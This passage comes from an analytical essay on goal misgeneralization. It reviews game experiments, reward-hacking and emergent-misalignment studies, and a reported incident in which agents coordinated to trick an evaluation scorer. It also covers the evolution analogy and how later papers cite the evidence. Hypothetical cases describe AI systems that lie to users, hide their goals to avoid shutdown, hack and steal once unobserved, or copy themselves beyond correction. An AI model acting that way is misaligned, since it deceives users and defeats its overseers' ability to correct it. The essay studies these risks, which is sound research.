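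One of the models also followed kinds of notes it had not seen in training, including star ratings and quality labels. Two models followed misleading notes even when the researchers told them to ignore the notes. "Choose the highest-rated option" is more like a goal than "choose A" because the model has to find the rating and interpret it. But a fixed rule could produce this behaviour, and Jia and Wu say their results do not show that the models have an internal goal.

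### Correct answers reached through suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, describes a more difficult case. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing code that treated the wrong test as a special case. The researchers encouraged the model to cheat, discarded the solutions that cheated, and trained it on the rest with the encouragement removed from the prompt.

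The model then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. The final answers in the training data were honest, but the reasoning behind them was often suspicious. In 32% of the examples, the reasoning included a stated intention to pass the tests, and some examples considered special treatment for the faulty test before rejecting it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer, so the training data was only partly correct. The post distinguishes its result from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

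The effect also depended on how often a model already cheated. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but made two models that already cheated often cheat less. The researchers think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. One commenter compared a trained model to humans, who do not pursue fitness either, but the experiment had no equivalent of the change from scarce food to supermarkets.

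### Training on bad data

Research on "emergent misalignment" has produced much broader changes in behaviour, but usually from flawed training data. In emergent misalignment, a model learns something narrow and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. According to Jia and Wu's summary, Betley and colleagues caused it by training models on narrow sets of misaligned examples, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in models that had learned to exploit their rewards.

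The data can be wrong without being harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training models on pairs of datasets that differed in a single claim, true in one dataset and false in the other. The more strongly a model still believed the true claim after training on the false one, the more misaligned it became.

In these studies, the feedback itself favours wrong answers or cheating, so they are not clean cases of goal misgeneralization. They still involve unintended generalization, because the models also behave badly outside the narrow training, and nothing in that training required them to.

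A few cases are harder to classify. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists unpopular aesthetic preferences among the kinds of data that can cause emergent misalignment, but an unpopular preference is not exactly an error. It also cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. That data may be correct, but a model that refuses fewer harmful requests has not necessarily acquired a new goal.

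Jia and Wu also checked for broader misalignment, using eight questions from Betley and colleagues' research. Their automated judge flagged none of the answers it scored from models trained with the notes. This suggests that learning a shortcut from correct answers may have narrower effects than learning from bad answers, although the check used only one judge and one scoring scheme.

The same distinction matters for a real incident, the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents involved coordinated for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. If their earlier training had rewarded them for fooling scorers, the cause was faulty feedback. If it had rewarded only genuine solutions, the agents might have learned to pursue the scorer's approval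 because it always accompanied a solution, much like the imaginary programming assistant that wanted people to click "merge". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wanted investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Classifying the July incident would require that information, just as the DeepMind team needed to know what InstructGPT's labelers had preferred.

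## Which steps of the evolution argument can the experiments support?

The evolution argument concludes only that a trained system *may* pursue the wrong goal. People who worry about future AI usually believe a good deal more than that. Their worry depends on six claims:

1. A system can keep its abilities while pursuing a goal other than its training objective.
2. Systems learn proxy goals because these are simpler than the objective or give more frequent feedback.
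3. Complex environments are full of such proxies.
4. The failure is common.
5. It persists in very capable systems.
6. In those systems it does severe harm.

Human evolution and the experiments support different parts of this list, and for some of the claims the 2022 papers rely on neither.

### Can the failure happen?

One clear case is enough to show that goal misgeneralization can happen. Humans are not a very clear case, because they meet the definitions only if one treats the genome and the brain as a single system and compares how many children people have with how many they could have had. The game agents avoid these problems, because programmers wrote the reward, gradient descent adjusted the network, and the same network ran past the coin.

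The 2021 preprint also reports a test of a CoinRun network that other researchers had trained and published while studying how to interpret such networks. Their analysis seemed to show that the network valued the coin. When the coin was moved, the network behaved just like the preprint's own agent and ran to the end of the level unless it bumped into the coin on the way. The researchers who trained it had not been trying to produce this failure.

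Part of the case that goal misgeneralization is possible rests on logic. Koch and colleagues compare it to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer the reward behind someone's actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. Similarly, many goals fit a trained agent's record of actions and rewards. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to settle on the coin when the coin and the end of the level always went together. One could even say that the agent made no mistake. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, because realistic tasks are also likely to contain proxies that follow the reward in training but not later.

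The logic shows that some networks fit the training data perfectly and are still competent at the wrong thing, but not that training would ever produce one. The experiments show that training can produce such networks, and they are far better evidence of this than the human case could be.

### Are proxies learned because they are simple or frequent?

People's concern for food fits the idea that learners tend to learn goals with frequent feedback, but it fits other explanations too. Researchers can't rerun human evolution with rarer meals to see whether a different taste develops, but they can run that kind of test in a game as often as they like. Experiments could therefore help more with this claim than with the others, though the 2022 papers include little testing of this kind.

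Koch and colleagues proposed that the CoinRun and cheese agents learned a position because a position is simple in terms of actions. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not measure simplicity. A commenter on the team's forum post pointed out that reaching the top right corner of a maze is a good deal more complex than always moving right, since the agent has to find its way around walls, yet the agents learned a position in both games. The commenter wondered whether a proxy is easier to correct when it is only slightly simpler than the intended goal. CoinRun seems to be a counterexample, because "move right" looks much simpler than "find the coin", but placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels was enough to cut the goal failures to about a third.

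The explanation by frequency also has a problem in Keys and Chests, because an agent that plays perfectly can pick up keys and open chests equally often. In a training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, it picks up 4 keys and opens 4 chests. Each chest uses up a key, so an agent can never open more chests than the number of keys it has picked up, but it can pick up keys that it never uses. Key pickups therefore exceed chest openings most early in training, when the agent is unskilled and often leaves keys unused. Frequency might still explain the result if habits from that stage last, which an experiment could check by varying how many keys go unused early in training.

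Later research also suggests that what is simple for a network may not look simple to a person. Few people would have predicted a network's preference for high numbers in the red channel of a picture, or that a new random seed could change it. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not try to predict such preferences. It says that inductive bias will probably make one outcome much more likely than the other in most cases, and expresses the hope that a better understanding of this bias will one day let researchers predict which. The Langosco paper supports the claim about simplicity mainly with other people's research on shortcuts in neural networks.

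### How many proxies are there?

The human case is more useful here because nobody arranged the ancestral environment to contain proxies for fitness, yet it contained many, including food, sex, friendship and love. It is still only one environment, though a very rich one.

Most of the games contain a proxy because a researcher put it there. CoinRun is a partial exception. Its makers built it to measure how well agents generalize to new levels, but by default the coin is at the far right of every level. This makes moving right a perfect proxy for reaching the coin, apparently without the makers intending it. The Langosco team only had to move the coin to expose the proxy.

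An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* collects more examples of this kind from image classification. One program learned to sort pictures of skin lesions into malignant and benign, and its makers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another group found a similar effect from surgical markings on the skin. A system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to find it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. A controversial study claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and its critics suggested that the people labelled as criminals were frowning while the others were smiling. (In a fifth case, a program told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, but there the researchers had chosen the pictures to produce that result.)

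These cases are good evidence that ordinary data contain proxies nobody planned, but they are less convincing as examples of systems with goals. The DeepMind team says one can interpret the first program as having the goal of detecting rulers, but a program that labels pictures does not plan or overcome obstacles, and it would probably count as a device under the Langosco test.

The team's other argument for abundance is about features of the world that never vary in training, such as the absence of a major war. If 20 yes-or-no features stay fixed throughout training, the system encounters only one of their 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible combinations. The training rewards don't directly limit what it does in the others, so an unlimited number of rules fit the rewards equally well. The system won't necessarily do something bad in those cases, because most of the features may be irrelevant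 to the task and a sensible rule may carry over.

### How common is the failure?

Human evolution provides very little evidence about how often goals misgeneralize. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, lists it among the evidence people have for assessing the risk from misaligned AI, but calls it "a single datapoint" that differs from the case of interest in many important ways. His list also includes present-day agents that play video games, which he expects to be very different from future systems. One critic of the evolution argument thinks an AI should be *more* likely than an animal to do what its training selected for, because evolution keeps changing which traits it favours, whereas engineers who train a picture classifier keep rewarding the same thing.

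The DeepMind team concedes that the experiments don't settle the matter either, because it designed many of its examples to show the failure. It also required the system in each example to behave badly in the new setting, visibly keep its abilities there, and be near-optimal at some non-trivial task, so that one could attribute a goal to it. These requirements excluded any system that generalized well.

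One member of the team later described on a forum how the examples came about, warning that he was going from memory and probably had some details wrong. The team wanted from the start for the agent in Monster Gridworld to keep collecting shields for too long, but getting this to happen took quite a lot of adjustment. In one version the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another it seemed to wander and never learned to plan a path, perhaps because apples and shields were so densely packed that planning had little benefit. The team probably fixed this by putting fewer of them on the grid or making the grid bigger.

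Tree Gridworld started as a version of the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The team couldn't find a training method that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. After quite a while, the team realized it could show a similar problem without shields, and once they were removed, the agent began to learn. The arithmetic example with Gopher, by contrast, worked immediately.

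Other attempts did not appear in the paper. In one, the team suspected that a language model that summarized news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and so might make some up when given a LessWrong essay that contained none. As far as the team member remembered, the model did sometimes invent facts. But the general impression was that it "does weird stuff", and the team could not interpret its behavior as the competent pursuit of another goal.

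Failed attempts matter for estimating how often goal misgeneralization occurs, because the published examples would look the same however many attempts had failed. If each idea has a probability p of working, a team that wants three designed examples will need to try 3/p ideas on average, which is 6 if half of them work and 60 if one in twenty does. The forum account suggests something between succeeding "immediately" and needing "lots" of attempts, but nobody appears to have counted them. The adjustments are also ambiguous evidence, because several of them made the agent competent, which it had to be before it could fail in this way. They therefore do not show that competent agents usually learn the right goal.

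The two cases "in the wild" arose without anyone trying to produce them, which makes them more informative than the designed cases. Ed Hughes, who had helped build the agent that follows a partner, told the DeepMind team about its behaviour, and the InstructGPT answer came from OpenAI's own paper. But both cases reached the team because somebody had noticed a system doing something odd, and systems that behave as expected are rarely written up.

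Later research has made part of the question measurable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found how small the share of informative levels has to be before agents misgeneralize in their games. Estimating how often real systems misgeneralize would also require knowing how small that share is in their training, which can't be learned from games.

### Does it persist in very capable systems?

No experiment in either paper can match the human case here, because people are highly capable and many of them know what selection favoured but are unmoved by it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* imagines evolution shouting at people that it really wanted them to stick to their genes, and says that they would not particularly care. The essay argues that an AI is likely, by default, to look at humans in the same way, and that it may understand what they would have wanted and carry on regardless.

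Human capability has also weakened the link between proxies and fitness. One writer gives the example of aspartame. Sweetness used to be a reliable sign of calories, and someone in the distant past might have predicted that it always would be. Then chemists made aspartame, which is much sweeter than sugar and provides far fewer calories for the same sweetness. The taste for sweetness had not changed, but people could now satisfy it in a new way.

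This comparison calls for care because our early ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. By the time people had the concept, their desires were already in place. The order is different for a language model, which learns many human concepts from text before anyone trains it to be helpful. It might therefore acquire a goal that refers to what people want, though this doesn't settle whether training would pick out that goal.

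The agents in the game experiments understood nothing about their own training. Gopher, the largest model in either paper with a known number of parameters, misgeneralized on an arithmetic task, but it had no plan to keep its habit. The evidence about model size is thin and somewhat mixed. *Goal Misgeneralization* notes that larger models, more data and more computing power often make systems more robust, and calls for research on how the failure changes with scale. In the later experiment where the correct answer was always option A, the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. If that pattern held generally, it would count against the claim.

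The DeepMind team offers a thought experiment instead of evidence. In it, two systems behave identically in training, but A1 has the intended goal, while A2 has an undesired goal and hides it to avoid being shut down.

The CoinRun agent could not tell training from testing, so levels with the coin in a new place exposed its proxy goal and largely corrected it. If a system like A2 existed, more varied training would not reveal its undesired goal, because it would behave well in any situation it recognized as part of its training. The example describes a greater danger than the games do, but A2's undesired goal and its knowledge of what would happen if it showed that goal are both assumed. The example leaves open how often training would produce such a system.

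The team thinks the people trying to catch A2 have one advantage. To deceive them, A2 must in some sense "know" that its actions are not what they intended, and they might be able to find that knowledge by examining the network's internal computation or by training other models to point out flaws in its answers. The team adds that a system might learn to deceive these checks as well.

Further training might also correct a wrong goal, since an AI system could keep learning after its release. On the forum, the DeepMind team argued that this makes little difference in principle, because a system with the wrong goal might take a single action that puts it beyond correction, such as running a copy of itself on a server that training does not reach. The variant of Tree Gridworld where trees cannot grow back is a modest example, since the agent's first serious mistake there is permanent.

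### How severe would it be?

Human evolution is a poor example of a misdirected goal leading to catastrophe, at least in evolutionary terms. There are about eight billion humans, and the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes the argument that by a count of genes they are "enormously successful". That count may be the wrong standard, but humans are flourishing by many measures.

The experiments show that a competent failure can be worse than a breakdown, as it was for the agent that followed the anti-expert. However, the worst results in these experiments were bad scores and advice on shoplifting.

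Both teams rely on theory and stories to argue for anything worse. Koch and colleagues cite a result by Alexander Turner and others, including Rohin Shah, that for most reward functions the optimal policy will try to avoid being shut down, roughly because an agent has more ways to earn reward while it is running. If this carries over to trained systems, the exact wrong goal a system learns matters less, since most wrong goals would give it a reason to resist correction. But the result is about optimal policies, and an agent that pursues the pictures of keys in its own inventory is far from optimal. *Goal Misgeneralization* cites the same work, and books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, for the claim that powerful systems with undesired goals could cause a catastrophe.

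The story of Alice's scheduling assistant is meant to show that an AI system can cause harm without having a goal of escaping or gaining power. The assistant's goal of booking restaurants is enough to make it lie to her. One such assistant might make a few people ill. The team then imagines a world with many powerful AI systems, where something that had always been fixed changes. A few systems fail, their failures change the world further, and this causes other systems to fail. The team cites Paul Christiano for this idea of a cascade.

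The example of the programming assistant that wants people to click "merge" extrapolates further. All the feedback the assistant receives is correct, but its understanding changes. It learns from reading the internet that it is a neural network and that researchers are watching it, so it does not start hacking until it is confident that nobody will notice. It then empties the bank accounts of people who try to stop it. A more ambitious version would wait until it had developed technology powerful enough to dominate the world.

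These stories are not evidence, and the team doesn't claim they are. They are useful because they show where a sceptic would have to object. A reader of the second story can accept that the assistant learns to pursue clicks and still doubt that it would keep this goal as its understanding grew, or that it could hide a theft of billions. The paper concludes only that goal misgeneralization is "a plausible mechanism for catastrophic risk".

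### Does the human case add any reason for concern?

So far, the human case seems most useful for the claims about capable systems and the number of proxies. Garfinkel questioned whether the human case is a reason for concern at all, although he called his argument a little sophistic and wasn't sure he endorsed it.

He asks what people would conclude if the facts were reversed and humans cared only about preserving their genes. Selection repeatedly updates genes according to the behaviour they produce, and training does the same to a network's parameters. One might then expect trained AI systems to care only about preserving their parameters, and such systems would have obvious reasons to resist their makers. If that discovery about humans would be alarming, it seems backwards to find the actual situation alarming too.

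The point can be put in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that trained systems will have dangerous goals, and let E be the observation that humans care about things besides their genes. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

A person's belief in H before looking is the average of what it would be after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. So if one of two findings would raise it, the other must lower it. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in H and expects E with 90% probability. If finding that humans care only about their genes would have raised that belief to 60%, observing E should lower it to (0.30 − 0.1 × 0.60)/0.9, or about 27%.

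The best reply is that Garfinkel's comparison matches up the wrong parts. In evolution, genes are both what gets adjusted and what gets counted. In machine learning, training adjusts the parameters, but the score counts whatever the designers chose, such as coins. So humans who cared only about spreading their genes could be evidence that a selected system comes to value its own parameters, which would be alarming, or that it comes to value its score, which would be good news for anyone who had chosen the score well. The evolution argument is about scores. If the discovery would have *lowered* the belief in H to 10%, the same formula gives about 32% after observing E.

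Neither calculation changes the starting figure by more than a few points. This is true whenever E was nearly certain beforehand, and few people would have expected humans to care only about passing on their genes. Garfinkel's argument is stronger on this point, although his reversal doesn't quite work.

One person who replied to him conceded much the same. In this person's view, selection requires only certain behaviour in certain situations, not the pursuit of a particular goal, and what a system does elsewhere depends on its inductive bias. Someone who accepts this already knows that many unwanted outcomes are possible, so the human example "doesn't really matter any more". Its one remaining role, on this view, was as a counterexample to the belief that the simplest goal that fits the training will always be the one the designers wanted. The example was useful for that purpose at the time,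 though CoinRun can also serve as a counterexample.

Garfinkel agreed with the general point about selection but would have preferred a wider study of how human goals formed, beyond the fact that people care about more than fitness. He used murder as an example. By high-end estimates, the average ancestor may have killed about a quarter of a person, so violence was sometimes advantageous, but it was often punished. Most people today have a strong aversion to killing, but it carries over imperfectly. Some people have little of it, it gives way under strong incentives, and it seems weaker when the weapon is a drone than when it is a rock. He graded human evolution "a B-" as a way of producing creatures that don't murder. The person replying thought even that grade was too generous unless AI systems will face situations much like those our ancestors faced. They suggested that researchers investigate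 language models directly, because people understand a model's "ancestral environment" far better. The 2026 experiments with misleading answer positions and reward notes are close to this proposal.

Neither paper discusses at length whether a capable system will adopt its training objective once it understands that objective. Inductive bias alone does not answer this question. The human case may still provide some evidence, but it is a single case, with the difference in timing described above.

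### Three readings of the experiments

The experiments in the 2022 papers can be read as replacing the human example. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimization had treated humans as, to some extent, an existence proof because its own maze was hypothetical. By 2022, researchers had run maze experiments, so showing that the failure exists no longer required settling whether fitness is an objective or whether a genome is the trained system. The DeepMind paper makes its whole case without mentioning human evolution, which would be hard to explain if the argument still needed it. Some later writing also treats the experiments as the primary evidence. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls such studies the "most direct empirical evidence" that goals can emerge spontaneously, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the failure through the coin game.

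Someone who thinks the experiments only illustrated an accepted conclusion can cite the researchers' stated aims. When Koch, Langosco and their team announced their results on the AI Alignment Forum in 2021, they hoped to help convince the wider machine-learning community, especially people who study robustness, of problems that they told forum readers "may already seem obvious to many in this community". They wanted their examples to become standard illustrations of goal misgeneralization, as a video of the boat-racing game CoastRunners had become for badly written rewards. In that game, an agent learned to collect points by driving in circles and never finished the race. They also wrote in the preprint that they hoped to make the risk "more tangible".

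The origin of the designs also fits this reading. Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests in 2019 as an environment for *showing* the problem, and Evan Hubinger suggested the idea behind the cheese maze the same year. In one early summary of the results, the writer was glad that somebody had "finally" run these experiments. The DeepMind team kept adjusting Monster Gridworld until the expected failure appeared. If it had never appeared, they would presumably have tried another game rather than changed their minds, so it is hard to see how the experiment could have been the basis of their belief.

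That is a fair description of why the researchers believed the claim, but they were writing for a different audience. A robustness specialist who had never taken the comparison with evolution seriously could learn something from watching the agent run past the coin. The experiment might establish the claim for that specialist, even if it only illustrates it for readers who already believed it.

The remaining possibility is that the experiments and the human example support different parts of the argument. The experiments show that the failure occurs in trained networks, and they let researchers change one thing at a time. For example, a few randomly placed coins largely removed the problem. But the experiments involve weak agents with no knowledge of their situation. Human evolution cannot be rerun and provides only one example, but humans are capable, they understand the process that shaped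 them, and nobody designed them to fail. Each kind of evidence roughly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but both are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs.

The 2021 preprint gives this division some support. It used experiments to demonstrate the failure and referred readers to the section with the evolution passage for reasons to expect that failure in "problems of interest". The division fits the later papers less well. If human evolution was supposed to support the claims about capable systems and severe harm, one would expect it to appear where the DeepMind team discusses catastrophe, but that discussion instead uses A1 and A2, a restaurant booking and a stolen fortune.

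## Do later writers cite the experiments, human evolution or both?

If the experiments replaced the human example, later writers should cite them where earlier writers cited evolution. With no trained network to cite as an example, Yudkowsky used natural selection as his "classic example" in 2016, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues treated humans as, to some extent, an existence proof.

This comparison covers eight texts that discuss goal misgeneralization: four research papers, two editions of an international review, a long report and a video script. The sample is small and not random. All eight texts use the term "goal misgeneralization" or a close variant, and writers who use a term tend to cite the papers that introduced it. A search for the term would miss anyone who makes the same argument in other words. The sample also leaves out the 2025 book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,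 the natural place to check whether Yudkowsky, one of the first people to use the evolution example, still relies on it.

### The games as standard examples

Koch and colleagues had hoped that their games would become standard illustrations of the failure, and CoinRun soon became one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it a "well-known toy example" and uses it to argue that specifying a goal correctly is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also illustrates the failure with CoinRun.

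*Superintelligent Agents* also broadens the term, suggesting that goal misgeneralization can be seen as including reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. None of the agents in the 2022 papers did anything like this, so CoinRun is weaker support for the broader use.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes its definition of goal misgeneralization from both 2022 papers and an example from the Langosco paper. It adds InstructGPT's answers about committing crimes as a "speculative larger-scale example", wording that keeps most of the DeepMind team's caution.

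The same paper gives a reason the failure matters that doesn't depend on the games or on evolution. Suppose a system plans ahead using a transition model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a reward model, which rates the predicted results. Better predictions usually make such a system more reliable, but if the reward model is biased, they can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

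In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has the goal of leaving parcels at reception, although the customer has moved upstairs. With a poor transition model, its plans work 60% of the time, so it leaves 60 of every 100 parcels at the wrong desk and gets lost with the rest. After its developers improve the transition model, its plans work 95% of the time and it leaves 95 at the wrong desk. An engineer who treated the wrong deliveries as an ordinary failure of generalization would have chosen this improvement, which makes them more frequent.

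### Humans for the intuition, CoinRun for the machine

Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated videos, uses both the experiments and human evolution in a script for a general audience. The channel first tells viewers that they are themselves an example of goal misgeneralization, then asks them to imagine an observer from another world who can watch life on Earth but can't read minds. The observer sees people in the Paleolithic pursue sex and rich food, then sees that in the 21st century the same drives no longer reliably lead to reproduction.

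This is a good way to present the human case, because an observer who can't read minds has to infer goals from behaviour, as the 2022 definitions require. The script also includes the change of environment that the Langosco paper's three sentences omit. It is less careful about what evolution selects for, stating that evolution has selected genes by a single metric, reproductive success, without mentioning the kind of objection that Sotala raised.

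The script then moves to CoinRun with the claim that "this kind of stuff happens all the time with AI too". According to a production note left in the text, this part is meant to "chain the intuition into a concrete ML scenario". The human case is there to make the idea intuitive, and the game shows that it can happen in a machine. However, neither the human case nor a single game can show that it happens "all the time" with AI.

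The script illustrates the danger from future systems with a thought experiment rather than the experiments or human evolution. It is much like the DeepMind team's thought experiment about A1 and A2, two systems that behave identically in training. In the script, the distribution shift needed for disaster could be tiny, because it might be enough that the system detects that training is over.

### Evolution in a report on scheming

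In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) refers readers to both 2022 papers for examples of goal misgeneralization. His own example is a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins but learns to pursue gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things in its training. If gold cupcakes later become easier to get than coins, it goes for the cupcakes. He describes this simpler failure before asking whether advanced AI systems might be schemers, which perform well in training as a way of gaining power later.

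Carlsmith then mentions that people sometimes cite human evolution as an "example of (or analogy for)" goal misgeneralization. This wording leaves open whether it is an example or only an analogy, a question the Langosco paper did not address when it used both descriptions. Carlsmith doesn't need to settle it, because his point is that humans are not an example of scheming. Few people have as many children as possible in order to gain power for their values later, although he thinks some ideological groups do something similar.

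In a footnote he describes a closer human parallel. Aliens are watching the Earth and want people to value having as many children as possible for its own sake. If they discover that people care about something else, they will destroy the planet 300 years later. Their only evidence is the birth rate. People who cared about the planet's future might then keep the birth rate high to deceive the aliens, while still valuing other things. For a full parallel, the aliens would also need to have produced humans through evolution, in an attempt to give them the right values.

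Later in the report, Carlsmith uses evolution to consider how a model's goal might change once the model understands its own training, a question the game experiments could not address. If the goal is slightly wrong at that point, further training will push the model towards one that earns more reward, but several goals might do so. The model could come to want what its designers rewarded, or something very close to it. It could also acquire a long-term goal of its own and seek reward only as a means to that goal, which would make it a schemer.

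Carlsmith offers a "loose analogy" for thinking about which motives are more likely. In it, human technology stays at its present level while natural selection continues for a vastly longer time. The people who eventually dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake, simply want as many children as possible, or pursue fitness to gain power for other long-term aims.

He finds some support for different answers. Many of the groups that have come closest to maximizing reproduction seem to have had an ideology and a long time horizon, which suggests that selection might favor schemers. But people already want children and a flourishing family, so selection might only need to strengthen those desires.

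Carlsmith says he has no clear conviction about what would happen, and he is wary of the comparison for several reasons. Evolution selects genomes rather than the brains they build, culture affects which human groups grow, and nothing in the human case clearly corresponds to an AI system's chance of escaping control in the future. He would prefer to imagine evolution selecting whole brains that could already represent the idea of fitness.

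Carlsmith is similarly cautious about reflection. Some people start with a tangle of impulses, think hard about ethics, and conclude that they really want to improve the very distant future. An AI system might arrive at a long-term goal this way, but he doubts that the human example is much evidence of what to expect. Many people never reflect like this, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

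His main reason for concern about scheming is that a very wide variety of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while the other goals that lead to good performance in training are much more specific. He doesn't draw this argument from evolution or the experiments. He also explains how this kind of counting can mislead. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals would offset the difference, and a training run may have many millions of updates. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system somewhat above human level trained with standard methods, and says this is a gut estimate.

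Carlsmith still finds evolution useful, but mostly for thinking about systems that understand their own training. He can cite the 2022 papers to show that networks can learn the wrong goal.

### What Google DeepMind took from its earlier paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites both 2022 papers when it defines goal misgeneralization. It uses their experiments to show that the failure exists, but for very little else, and it explains the sources of misalignment without the human example. Four of the seven people who wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* contributed to the plan, and they were probably the group most likely to use the experiments as evidence of serious danger.

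They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues an unwanted long-term goal and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They identify three factors it would require in combination. They consider planning ability very likely to arise as systems improve, and they think training will probably reward some misaligned goal because specification gaming is so common. They are least certain that goal misgeneralization will turn this into an undesirable *long-term* goal, which they rate as "very unlikely to plausible". As of April 2025, they had examples of goal misgeneralization but had not seen it produce long-term goals.

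Invented numbers show how much depends on that last step. Suppose the chance of planning ability is 95%, the chance that training rewards a misaligned goal is 90%, and the chance of the remaining step is p. If the three are independent, then

P(deceptive alignment) = 0.95 × 0.90 × p ≈ 0.86p.

With p = 1% the result is about 0.9%, and with p = 30% it is about 26%. CoinRun doesn't help anyone choose between these values, because its agent had no goal that extended beyond the level it was playing.

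The 2025 paper also retells the story of the programming assistant that wanted people to click "merge". All the feedback was correct in the 2022 version, but in the new one the assistant earns rewards according to how many of its changes people put into use, even if those changes contain subtle faults. Shah and colleagues list this as an incorrect input to training, so the assistant's goal now comes partly from specification gaming. They still say the rewards fit both the goal of writing good code and the goal of getting changes accepted. The revised story may be more realistic, but it is no longer a clean example of goal misgeneralization.

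Google DeepMind's example of faulty feedback and goal misgeneralization occurring together is a published language-model experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024). Models trained where they could earn rewards through minor tricks, such as flattering users, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that determined their reward. The experiment is closer than a coin game to the systems Google DeepMind is worried about, but its feedback was faulty from the start.

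The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one that uses the coin game, is more doubtful about how much the failure matters. It reports "little evidence" that goal misgeneralization is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, but treats faulty goals and feedback as one of the main causes. It also says the evidence is mixed on whether goal misgeneralization will become easier or harder to address as systems improve. The 2026 experiments with answer positions and reward notes don't overturn this assessment, because researchers arranged the training data to produce the failure.

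### The comparison in a table

The table shows what each text offers in support of a particular claim. Some texts have more than one row because the writer also uses evolution elsewhere for a different purpose, as Carlsmith does.

| Text | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | A system can competently pursue the wrong goal | Experiments, with InstructGPT as a speculative case |
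| Carlsmith | A system can learn a goal other than the one rewarded | Both, though he leaves open whether evolution is an example or an analogy |
| Carlsmith | Further training might produce a schemer | Evolution as a loose analogy, but mainly the number of goals that would lead to scheming |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Goal misgeneralization is now a major cause of misalignment | Neither: it finds little evidence for the claim |
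| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | A correct goal specification is not enough | Experiments (CoinRun) |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Systems can learn unintended goals that fit their training | Experiments, through citations of both 2022 papers |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Such goals could be long-term and lead to deception | Neither: they use a theoretical argument and a hypothetical case |
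| Rational Animations | Changed conditions can expose a wrong goal | Both, with humans first |
| Rational Animations | A capable system could hide its goal and cause a catastrophe | Neither: it uses a thought experiment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A system can learn the wrong goal in training | Experiments (CoinRun) |
| *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) | Training can lead to goals that people did not want | Experiments (Keys and Chests) |

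Seven of the eight texts discuss whether the failure can happen. All seven draw on the 2022 research, and two also mention human evolution. At least in this sample, the experiments have largely replaced the human example as evidence that the failure can happen. Writers mostly support claims about deception and catastrophe with theory and hypothetical cases, as the DeepMind team did in 2022.

These counts are better evidence of what writers find persuasive, or convenient to cite, than of what supports the argument. A technical author who needs a reference for "goal misgeneralization" will naturally choose the papers that defined it. The coin game is also easy to explain in two sentences or show in a video, but its popularity doesn't make it more informative about systems that understand their own training. The texts are not fully independent, because two are editions of the same review and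 one shares authors with the DeepMind paper.

The Rational Animations script oversimplifies the result when it describes the agent as "completely ignoring the coin". The same overstatement appears in the 2021 preprint.

### Critics of the comparison with evolution

Criticism of the human example is better evidence of whether the argument still depends on it. Pope's objection is about the difference between slow selection on genes and fast learning within a lifetime. Even if he is right, the CoinRun result stands, because gradient descent adjusted that agent's network directly. The result also stands if Sotala is right that fitness is not the score natural selection uses, because programmers wrote CoinRun's score.

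Garfinkel likewise treated evolution and game-playing agents as separate pieces of evidence. He discounted each for a different reason, so a better argument about evolution would not resolve his doubt about the game-playing agents.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why sceptics remain unconvinced by the argument that AI systems will pursue their goals in catastrophic ways. It accepts the Keys and Chests result as an example of goal misgeneralization but disputes what follows from it. It accurately describes the agent as having developed the goal of collecting keys *alongside* the goal of opening chests.

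The paper points out that a system could be misaligned in a trivial way. For example, nobody would expect a system to take over the world because it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. An argument that ends in human disempowerment needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. One candidate is "rapid swamping", in which a system values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh any disvalue the system places on disempowering people.

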